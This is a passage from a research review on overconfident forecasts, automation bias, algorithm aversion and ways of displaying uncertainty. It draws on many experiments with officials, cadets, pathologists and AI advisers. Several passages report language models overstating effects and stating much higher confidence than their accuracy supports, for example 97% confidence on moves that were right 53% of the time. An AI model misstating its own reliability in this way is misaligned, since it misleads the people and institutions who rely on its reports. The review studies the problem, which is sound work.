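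The study did not test whether the overstated effects led to worse plans. Seven of the nine models that completed enough runs chose plans worth 5% to 7% of the cost of making no change. Astra never chose a voice agent, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash chose one in 36% of its plans. Exaggerating the number of repeat calls should, if anything, have made the voice agent less attractive.

The models seemed biased against recommending no change. At two of the banks, no available plan reliably beat the current arrangement, but no model explicitly recommended keeping it. Gemini 3.8 Flash left operations unchanged in three of its four runs at those banks, but it did the same in 75% of its runs overall, mostly at banks where a change would have helped.

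### Why institutions ask for one number

Even if a model gives a well-calibrated range, an institution may discard it. Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, uses that phrase for exact predictions and estimates that rest on stronger assumptions than the evidence can support. "Incredible" here means "not credible". Manski, an economist who writes mainly about conventional policy analysis, lists six practices that contribute to it:

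- Conventional certitude: people generally accept a prediction as true, although it may be false.
- Dueling certitudes: analysts make contradictory predictions from different assumptions.
- Conflating science and advocacy: analysts choose assumptions that lead to the conclusion they want.
- Wishful extrapolation: analysts extend their findings to new conditions using untenable assumptions.
- Illogical certitude: analysts draw an unfounded conclusion through an error in logic.
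- Media overreach: journalists or researchers publicise findings too early or exaggerate them.

Manski's main example of conventional certitude is the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed laws will cost. In 2017 it estimated that a bill to repeal parts of Obamacare would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The office said the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. In 1996 the economist Alan Auerbach said of similar estimates for tax changes that an honest figure could often be half or twice the published one. By that standard, the range for the 2017 bill would be about $170 billion to $670 billion.

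Forecasters have reasons to give a single figure without a range. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the economist Charles Manski that he expected Congress to be highly displeased if the office expressed uncertainty. The econometrician Jerry Hausman told Manski in 1988 that clients need a single figure, not a range. Statistical agencies may also fear that admitting doubt will endanger their funding.

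A single number saves effort and gives people who disagree a common starting point, as the budget office's figures do for both parties in Congress. Manski accepts these advantages in limited contexts, but finds little evidence that people in general can't cope with uncertainty. He also warns that policymakers who believe a prediction is exact will see no value in gathering more information. In the clinic example, a region that is certain of low demand expects to learn nothing by waiting, so it will see no reason to keep the clinic open.

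Forecasts can also start to sound more certain as they pass from modellers to politicians. *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy* describes interviews about a conventional model of minimum alcohol prices in the UK. Those who presented the model's findings knew the danger of sounding too certain, but many interviewees thought the policy debate had left out much of the uncertainty. One academic did not expect ministers to promise "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35", but wanted them to acknowledge that the figure was an estimate.

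### How a probability becomes "high risk"

Suppose a lender labels applicants "high risk" if a model puts their chance of default at 20% or more. Applicants at 21% and 60% get the same label, while an applicant at 19% gets a different one. If the model is calibrated, about 79 of every 100 applicants at 21% will repay. A loan officer who sees only the label may still assume that an applicant at 21% will default, and that excess certainty comes from the label rather than the forecast.

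A label can be legitimate if the institution has decided what it means. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which concerns European food safety assessments, notes that "safe" implies some acceptable level of certainty. Once someone has defined that level, assessors can call a product safe or unsafe without further qualification.

The right threshold depends on the decision. For the clinic, it was 93.3%. If the region receives the forecast as "low demand expected", based on an 80% threshold that someone chose for another purpose, it cannot tell whether to wait.

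### People are overconfident too

An institution that distrusts a model's confidence may turn to its own officials, but they may be no better calibrated. Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

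The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have received by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Nearly all of the officials (96%) would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer.

The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were asked to judge. Friedman gave some of them a statement, such as that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and gave others its opposite. The average probabilities for the two versions should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%. This could matter when an official asks only whether demand will stay low, not whether it will recover.

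Spending two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the officials' average score from 0.291 to 0.274 (lower is better), which is still worse than always answering 50%. Most questions were about current facts rather than future events. The officials were even more overconfident about future events, though those questions may have been harder.

The survey measured quick, intuitive judgements, and officials may do better when they have time, colleagues and formal procedures. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian government intelligence unit, which found the analysts underconfident. Replacing a model with human judgement could therefore make an institution's forecasts more or less overconfident, depending on who makes them and how.

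## How people respond to a confident forecast

Suppose the health authority's model gives a 98% chance of low demand, while the clinic's doctors report that families are moving back to the area. The manager might follow the model and close the clinic, or trust the doctors and wait. Closing it despite the doctors' evidence could be automation bias, which also includes missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

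### Measuring automation bias

A person makes an error of commission by acting on a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, if the authority's software flags clinics where demand may recover, managers may never look into a clinic it missed.

Researchers usually count errors of commission by asking people for their own answer, giving them advice that is sometimes wrong, and recording how often they abandon a correct answer. Counting errors of omission requires a machine that stays silent about a problem people could have found for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that older, non-AI automation led to both kinds of error in settings such as aviation. Recent experiments with military cadets, pathologists and parole decisions did not measure omissions, although omissions may matter more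 when an option closes because nobody considered it.

Agreement with a machine is weak evidence of bias, because people can reach the same answer on their own. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 American laypeople to grant or deny parole, using profiles built from Florida arrest records. A simulated AI system gave recommendations that were right half the time, so anyone who ignored it would have agreed with it in about 50% of cases. Participants agreed with it in 58.9% of cases. Following it blindly in about 18% of cases and ignoring it in the rest would produce the same figure (0.18 + 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.59).

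When the recommendations came with a chart of the system's supposed ethnic bias, agreement was 56.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Officials and algorithmic scores

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, in which participants played members of a school board and had to choose which of three new teachers to let go. Each teacher had a written assessment from the personnel department and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and others that human consultants had. All read that it was 95% accurate.

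The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the assessment. The set-up resembles the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who had a good record but lost her job because of an algorithmic score.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
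| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Among citizens, the differences between algorithm and consultants could be due to chance. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm. They took part in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused families of fraud with the help of an algorithm that used nationality to assess risk. A third of the officials mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of algorithms in government. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and could be due to chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore attribute the officials' reluctance mainly to the scandal.

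The second experiment also tested "selective adherence", the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants who saw a Moroccan surname for the lowest-scoring teacher dismissed her 12.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for those who saw a typical Dutch surname. This is fairly weak evidence, because the difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. Most of the gap came from participants who thought the consultants had produced the score, though that pattern could be due to chance.

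The officials, by contrast, dismissed the low-scoring teacher less often if she had a Moroccan surname (5.0%) than if she had a Dutch one (8.3%). The scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination, or they may have wanted to appear fair in a survey run by a government-owned panel.

The experiments provide no evidence that people defer more to a score when it is called algorithmic. But they can't show whether people were right to override the score, because the task had no correct answer. About nine in ten participants rejected a score they had been told was 95% accurate, and they could equally have been ignoring good advice. They also had the contrary evidence in the same table, whereas a busy official might have to look for it.

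### When the advice sounds well tested

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) varied how reliable the advice sounded. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The adviser had either completed extensive testing and training for the task or was still going through it.

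Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. Young members of the public changed theirs almost equally often in the two cases, 11.7% and 11.4% of the time. Kahn and colleagues drew this second group from a full sample of 9,000 adults, who changed their answers more often for the well-tested adviser. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference among either the cadets or the young members of the public.

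Kahn and colleagues decided at random whether the advice would be correct, so the adviser's description had nothing to do with accuracy. The cadets' behaviour still seems sensible, since a well-tested adviser ought to be right more often. Giving more weight to confident advice can therefore make a careful reader easier to mislead when the confidence is unearned.

In the easier trials, where people could check the answer against a guide, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets in 3.9%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets.

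West Point's training may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment does not establish this. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public, although the adjusted rates account for this. They took part in 2025, three years after the public.

### Why people defer

Following a machine saves effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with an experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites as evidence of automation bias. They asked 2,784 people to check ten figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. They had planted errors in some of the figures. About half of the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the rest also had to correct them.

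When people had to correct any AI figure they rejected, they rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the others). The extra work made people more accepting of the AI's figures, whether right or wrong. A lender that asks its loan officers for a written justification only when they override the model gives them a similar reason to accept the model's forecasts.

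Early trust is another proposed cause. Beck and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people relied more on a system if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. In their own experiment, some participants saw three correct figures at the start and others saw three wrong ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how they judged the next seven. Participants who had expressed more favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors and were less accurate. Beck and colleagues did not assign these attitudes at random, so some other difference between enthusiasts and sceptics could explain the result. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% had no clear effect.

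Some apparent deference may simply be a lack of knowledge. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. A forecast is even harder to check, because nobody can look up the right answer yet.

Time pressure may also increase reliance on a machine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The specialists first worked alone, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with estimates from a working AI system. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images.

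Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a common type of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the specialist switched sides of that threshold to agree with it. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38, so specialists abandoned a correct judgement in about 7% of all estimates made with AI. The rate would be higher if it counted only cases where the specialist had first been right and the AI was wrong. But some specialists might have changed their minds on a second look even without AI, and the experiment had no second unaided round to check this.

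The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. There were 19 harmful changes in each condition, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the time limit and 19.4 without it.

The specialists gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own, and slightly more under time pressure. Averaging one's estimate with an adviser's is reasonable if the adviser is about as good as oneself, but it can still change a decision that depends on a threshold. In the clinic example, the threshold for closing at once was 93.3%, so a manager who puts the chance of low demand at 90% should wait. If the manager gives equal weight to the model's overconfident 98%, the average is 94%, and the clinic closes.

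The specialists relied less on the AI when they had more experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates. But they were more confident when they had AI support, and they relied on it more when they felt confident in the result.

Finally, people may feel less responsible when a machine seems to be in charge. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe this theory, in which the machine acts as a "moral buffer" between officials and the consequences of their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability. But none of these experiments tested this explanation, because none varied who would have to answer for a mistake.

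### Predictions about oneself

Naito and Shirado ran four experiments, with 1,305 participants in all, on people who believe that a machine has predicted their behaviour. The first two used the game described earlier. In it, hearing of an AI prediction more than tripled the odds that people would take only the uncertain box and give up a guaranteed dollar.

In the second experiment, with 601 people, 45% gave up the dollar when an "AI system" had supposedly made the prediction, compared with 15% when a random generator had filled the box. Other participants first had a short conversation with a chatbot that asked about their attitudes to risk and luck and ended by implying that it knew what they would do. Of these participants, 42% gave up the dollar, so the conversation did not increase the effect.

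Naito and Shirado explain the choice by distinguishing two ways of reasoning that philosophers have long debated in Newcomb's paradox. People who reason causally think that the money is already in the box or it isn't, so taking both always gains a dollar. People who reason evidentially treat their own choice as a clue to what the system predicted. Someone who takes only the box might think that a good predictor would have foreseen this and put three dollars in it.

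Even evidential reasoning justifies giving up the dollar only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. If it is right with probability p, taking only the box is worth 3p dollars on average, and taking both the box and the dollar is worth 1 + 3(1 − p). Participants expected the AI to be right about 62% or 63% of the time on average, and those who gave up the dollar made similar estimates to those who kept it. At 62%, taking only the box is worth $1.86 and taking both is worth $2.14. Many participants therefore seem to have acted as if the prediction were more reliable than they thought it was.

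The third experiment used three invented stories, including one about a job candidate who has interviewed at one company and been invited to interview at another. The first company makes offers only to candidates it predicts will not interview elsewhere. Its decision is already final, so turning down the second interview cannot help the candidate, but some participants did so anyway. Across the three stories, participants made the equivalent choice more often when an AI (27%) or a human expert (37%) had made a prediction than when there was no prediction (11%).

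In the fourth experiment, 201 people played the box game five times and saw the result after each round. For about half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both, so the box was always empty. Some of them kept taking only the box, even after doing so had won them nothing and shown the prediction to be wrong. The share who took only the box fell over time but was still about 31% in the last round. That is twice the share in the second experiment's random condition, although those participants had played only once.

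The AI's prediction never changed, but it came true more often as more of these participants learned to take both. Across all participants in the fourth experiment, its accuracy rose from 51% to 59%. Someone who looked only at the accuracy figures might wrongly conclude that the system was improving.

These results apply to individuals who face a prediction about themselves. The health authority's model predicts what patients will do, not whether the authority will close the clinic, so the managers have no reason to treat their own decision as a clue to what the model predicted. The experiments are more relevant to the people whom institutions make predictions about. For instance, someone who never applies for a loan because they assume the bank's model has already rated them a bad risk gives up an option before the bank has made any decision.

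### Algorithm aversion

In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Rejecting good advice can close options, as can following bad advice. If the clinic's model correctly forecast a recovery and the manager dismissed it, the region would lose a clinic it needed.

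It is hard to say how common algorithm aversion is. Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably includes many people who already had the right answer and kept it. The calculation uses about as many trials as it would if it covered all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice agreed with the person's first answer.

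Other research suggests that people can be more open to advice from algorithms than from other people. Rosbach and colleagues cite findings that people typically move about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards someone else's advice. People moved about 45% of the way in a study of advice from algorithms, and the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' own study moved about 51%.

Whether people defer too much or too little to a machine seems to depend partly on how they have seen it perform. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it does better than humans overall. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. A forecasting model that has worked well for years may therefore get the least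 scrutiny, so its users could be slow to notice when conditions change and it becomes overconfident. After a public failure, the same users might reject its good forecasts too.

Task difficulty and knowledge of AI also affect which tendency is stronger, according to research that Beck and colleagues summarise. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that their participants deferred less than pilots and doctors had in earlier studies because they had little experience of reliable algorithms or, in the officials' case, because they had just seen an algorithm do great harm. They expect deference to grow if officials start using systems that perform well.

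### How large and how general deference is

Most people in these experiments didn't follow the machine's advice when it was wrong, but a substantial minority did. The adjusted rates of 8% for cadets and 18% for the public are the clearest estimates, because they include only cases where the advice was wrong. The pathologists' 7% is a share of all their estimates, and earlier medical studies using a similar measure found between 6% and 11%. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

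Little of this deference is specific to machines. The Dutch participants and the West Point cadets treated human and algorithmic advice similarly, except for the officials who trusted the algorithm less. Naito and Shirado found a somewhat larger effect for human experts. An authority that replaced its model with an equally confident consultant might have the same problem.

Deference also seems weaker among people doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that five of the studies that found automation bias used online workers with no stake or expertise in the tasks. Three studies in which experts did realistic versions of their own work found much weaker evidence of the bias. Four studies found none, and all four used experts on suitable tasks.

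None of the experiments described here tested whether exaggerating a stated probability changed what people decided. Kahn and colleagues came closest, with their descriptions of how well tested the adviser was. People can also be expected to defer to long-range forecasts more than these rates suggest, because they have less to check them against. The cadets had a guide to compare with the aircraft, the pathologists had the tissue itself, and the Dutch participants had a written assessment that contradicted the score. An official reading a forecast of traffic in 2045 has no such direct check, and may have no estimate of their own to defend.

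## How displays of uncertainty change decisions

An official who can't check a forecast has to rely on how the forecaster presents it. Showing uncertainty can make either action or inaction look more sensible. The Met Office (2018), Britain's national weather service, illustrated this with two winter forecasts for road managers. In Norfolk, there seemed to be no need to act on a lowest road temperature of 3°C, but a 10% chance of freezing on the same night seemed a good reason to prepare. In Herefordshire, a lowest temperature of 0.5°C might have led a manager to treat the road, but with a 0% chance of freezing, treatment seemed unnecessary.

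### What each display shows

A numerical probability gives the chance of one event, such as a 30% chance of rain. Weather forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and if it rains in 30 of 100 runs, the raw forecast is 30%. They can correct that figure using past results. *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016) describes how people misread these probabilities. Some think 30% means it will rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area, when it should mean that it rains on about 30% of similar days. People also sometimes treat a small chance as no chance.

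A range gives a lower and an upper value, ideally with the chance that the truth lies between them. To make an 80% range from 100 model runs, a forecaster can drop the ten highest and ten lowest results. Readers may take the two ends as firm limits, although one outcome in five should fall outside them. They may also misunderstand what the range describes. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a reader who sees a range for the day's high temperature and takes its lower end to be the day's low.

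A quantile dotplot shows a forecast as dots above a scale. To make one with 20 dots, the designer divides the forecast into 20 equally likely slices, puts a dot in each and stacks the dots that fall close together. Each dot then represents a 5% chance. If two of the 20 dots for a bus lie before the seven-minute mark, a passenger who reaches the stop in seven minutes has a 10% chance of missing it. Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) introduced these plots in *When(ish) is My Bus?* and found that people's estimates of probability varied about 1.15 times less than with a smooth curve. On a small screen, the advantage disappears if there are too many dots to count.

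A confidence score is the probability that an AI model assigns to its own answer. Software can calculate it from the probabilities the model used to choose its words, or ask the model for a number. The two methods can give very different results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared them on 554 moves that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made in a puzzle. The model was right 53% of the time, but its average confidence was 97% by the first method and 55% by the second. A reader who sees "97% confident" may assume that someone has checked the figure against the model's record.

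A worded hedge replaces the number with a phrase such as "likely" or "I'm not sure". Careful organisations decide in advance which probabilities each phrase covers, but many writers and language models use these phrases without set ranges. Grounds cites research in which readers took "likely" to mean anything from about 50% to 100%, and "possible" to mean anything from 0% to 100%.

A conformal prediction set lists every outcome that the forecaster can't rule out at a chosen level of confidence. Suppose the health authority's model gives probabilities for three outcomes at a clinic: demand stays low, recovers partly or recovers fully. The authority wants its sets to contain the true outcome at least 80% of the time. It looks up nine past clinics that the model did not learn from, and notes the probability the model had given to what actually happened at each:

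95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30%, 10%

If the next clinic is like these nine, its figure is equally likely to fall in any of ten places: above 95%, in one of the eight gaps between their figures, or below 10%. In eight of the ten, the figure is at least 30%, so the authority lists every outcome to which the model gives 30% or more.

| Clinic | Stays low | Recovers partly | Recovers fully | Conformal set |
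| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 62% | 31% | 7% | Stays low, or recovers partly |
| B | 90% | 8% | 2% | Stays low |

The cut-off comes from the model's record, so an overconfident model gets larger sets. If the last two figures in the list were 5% and 2%, the cut-off would drop to 5%, and clinic A's set would contain all three outcomes.

The 80% applies to all the sets taken together, and clinic B's set could still be wrong. If three quarters of the clinics are in towns, the sets could be right 90% of the time in towns and only 50% in the countryside, and still be right 80% of the time overall. Closing at once required a 93.3% chance of low demand in the earlier example, so clinic B's set is not enough to justify it. The guarantee also no longer holds if conditions change, because the next clinic would not be like the nine in the record.

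### Salting roads and catching buses

*The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) reports three experiments in which participants ran a road-salting company. On each of 120 simulated nights, they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to pay for salt. If they didn't salt and the roads froze, they paid a much larger penalty. They learned the actual temperature straight away and earned more real money the better they did.

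The best strategy is to salt whenever the chance of freezing exceeds the cost of salting divided by the penalty. If salting cost $1,000 and the penalty were $6,000, the threshold would be about 17%. A person who waits until freezing seems likely will therefore salt too rarely, which Grounds reports was the most common error in the task.

Participants who saw uncertainty estimates as well as the temperature salted more often when salting was worthwhile and less often when it was not. The estimates therefore improved people's choices rather than just making them more cautious, though the choices were still worse than the best strategy. People who received a direct recommendation without an uncertainty estimate did no better than people who saw only the temperature, and adding a recommendation to the estimate brought no further improvement.

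*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports that people became reluctant to act when weather forecasts were less accurate, and that uncertainty estimates reduced this reluctance. This matters to planners because forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they reach.

Most of this work tested university students. Grounds ran three more versions of the task, two of them with a general online population, to see whether probabilities would confuse people who are less comfortable with numbers. People with better numerical skills made better decisions, but seeing a probability did not make any group's decisions substantially worse.

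Fernandes and colleagues tested more kinds of display on a different problem, when to leave for a bus. They analyzed data from 408 people, who each made up to 40 decisions. In one scenario, participants earned 8 coins per minute watching television at home and 14 per minute at brunch with friends, but lost 14 per minute at the bus stop. If they missed the bus, they had to wait for a later one. The coins converted into a bonus of about one to two dollars.

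Fernandes and colleagues compared the average payoff from each choice with the best payoff available. By the last trial, people who saw a 50-dot plot earned 97% of the best payoff, 5 percentage points more (95% interval 2 to 8) than people who saw only the most likely arrival time. The dot-plot group's choices were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 points, about 4 less than in the other group. People who saw a curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each minute did nearly as well.

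Text displays were less reliable than the plots. Each gave one time and the chance that the bus would come then or later. The versions that used a 60% or a 99% chance worked almost as well as the plots, but people who saw an 85% chance learned very little and ended up close to those who saw no uncertainty. The probability in the text has to suit the decision, as does the cut-off for a "high risk" label.

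People using the best displays improved by about 5 points over the experiment, so much of their advantage came from practice. Bus passengers and road managers can also practise, because they see the result of each decision within hours, but planners of large projects can't practise this way.

### Hedges on AI advice

A hedge on AI advice is useful if it leads people to reject wrong advice more often than right advice. Poelitz and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 210 British adults. In their puzzle, a person described a piece to an AI system, which chose one from a set of 24 on a board the person could not see. Participants read recorded exchanges and said whether they would accept the AI's move. The AI was right only about 36% of the time.

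| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| The description, plus hedges when the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

People who saw only the original message could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped because people could compare the piece with what they had asked for. Hedging about half of the wrong moves helped further, but the experimenters could do this only because they already knew which moves were wrong.

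A working system has to base its hedges on its own uncertainty. When Poelitz and colleagues placed hedges this way, 29 of the 42 were on wrong moves and 13 were on right ones. Acceptance of those 13 right moves dropped from 87% to 49%.

If every hedge lowers acceptance by 40 percentage points, whether the advice is right or wrong, the overall effect depends only on which advice is hedged. Poelitz and colleagues calculated that hedging whenever the AI was more unsure than usual would flag 57% to 68% of wrong moves, but also 41% to 48% of right ones. Acceptance would then fall by about 23 to 27 points for wrong moves and 16 to 19 points for right ones. Hedging often lowers reliance on both good and bad advice because people respond to the hedge, which is only loosely related to whether the advice is right.

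Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Out of 100 moves in the puzzle, hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty led people to accept about four fewer wrong moves and seven fewer right ones than the description alone did, though these differences could be due to chance. That is a bad trade if both kinds of error are equally harmful. But in the clinic example, wrongly closing left the region 28 worse off than waiting, while waiting needlessly lost only 2. An institution facing similar losses would gain from the same imperfect hedges, provided that people who doubted the forecast waited rather than giving up on the decision.

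AI models often contain information about their own reliability that readers never see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to judge how likely it was that a language model's answers were right. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants had more confidence in the right one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

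Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were also more confident when the model used a phrase that expressed more certainty, from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". To simulate an honest model, the researchers then kept only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal probability. With these responses, people judged the model's reliability better, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

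Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge that the multiple-choice questions required. When they replaced the model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers to the same questions. Learning that the model was unsure did not help them because they had no better answer of their own. Poelitz and colleagues cite a similar finding from a 2020 study, in which people followed an AI more often when its confidence score was high but made no better decisions overall because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

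Practice can also make people more selective about when they rely on an AI. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people learned to correct for an AI's miscalibration after repeatedly seeing its stated confidence and then the outcome. Foster and Hart's method makes a similar correction using a written record rather than mental judgment, and both require knowing the outcomes.

Other attempts to improve reliance on AI have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. The methods tested, such as explanations, improved reliance in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the results offer little evidence about officials who know their subject.

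### Whether people resent uncertainty

Some forecasters expect officials to ignore a range, or to resent it as a former head of the Congressional Budget Office thought Congress would.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports only a small loss of trust when uncertainty was given as numbers. In the first of five experiments, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version said that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some participants also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the numbers averaged 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop for the range could be due to chance.

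Across four experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, expressing uncertainty as a range lowered trust in the numbers by 0.15 of a standard deviation, while expressing it in a sentence lowered trust by 0.55. A range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the numbers. The researchers also ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a story about unemployment. Readers who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure less certain than readers who saw only 3.9%, but trusted it no less.

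The claim that people ignore uncertainty has more support. Adding only "estimated" or "around" to a number did not make it seem any less certain. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, there was no clear change in how uncertain people thought the number was. If officials read ranges in the same way, they may not see much difference between an honest range and an overconfident one half as wide. But the participants had no context for judging whether a range was wide. A planner might notice the width if one end of the range meant a half-empty road.

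These experiments concerned present or past facts and measured trust rather than decisions. People may react differently to forecasts, because they expect them to be uncertain. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, concluded from weather experiments that numerical probabilities increase trust in a forecast, and that people find forecasts more plausible when the uncertainty is stated. LeClerc and Joslyn also found higher trust in the road-salt experiments. Participants in that task see when forecasts are wrong, and after a freezing night, a forecaster who gave a 30% chance of frost looks less mistaken than one who predicted 2°C.

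*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study with contrary evidence, in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range rather than a single number.

People may not comply with a warning even when it leaves out the uncertainty. Grounds cites interviews with residents who were under mandatory evacuation orders for hurricanes Hugo and Andrew, and only 42% of them had left their homes. Nobody knows how many would have left if the orders had included probabilities. But in a later experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, which Grounds also cites, people were more likely to follow explicit advice when it came with a numerical probability.

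The experiments with students, online workers and BBC readers give forecasters little reason to fear that numerical ranges will destroy trust. But they did not test people who have to defend a budget in Congress. An official may understand a range and still object to it because an opponent could quote its worst figure.

### Waiting and asking for more

If overconfident forecasts lead institutions to close options too early, people who see a forecast that accurately shows its uncertainty should more often wait, ask for more information or choose a step they can reverse. These experiments give very little evidence on whether they do.

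In the road-salt task, participants could salt or not salt, but could not pay for a better forecast later in the evening. In the bus task, participants could keep open the chance of catching the bus by leaving early and waiting at the stop. They had to fix their departure time in advance and could not revise it as the bus approached, so leaving early was a precaution rather than a way of learning. Van der Bles and colleagues did not ask participants to make a decision. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had to answer every multiple-choice question and could not pass any to an expert, so those who recognised a doubtful answer could do nothing useful about it.

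Poelitz and colleagues came closest to testing whether hedges lead people to seek more information. Instead of accepting or undoing a move, their participants could ask the AI to explain or verify it, or could give a more specific instruction. But the main results count all three alternatives to acceptance together, so they can't show whether a hedge led people to seek information or just to reject the move. The exchanges were also prerecorded, so the participants' choices had no consequences. Grounds mentions an experiment in which people had to request uncertainty estimates to see them, and did. They were asking for more detail about an existing forecast, which is easier than delaying a decision until a new forecast arrives.

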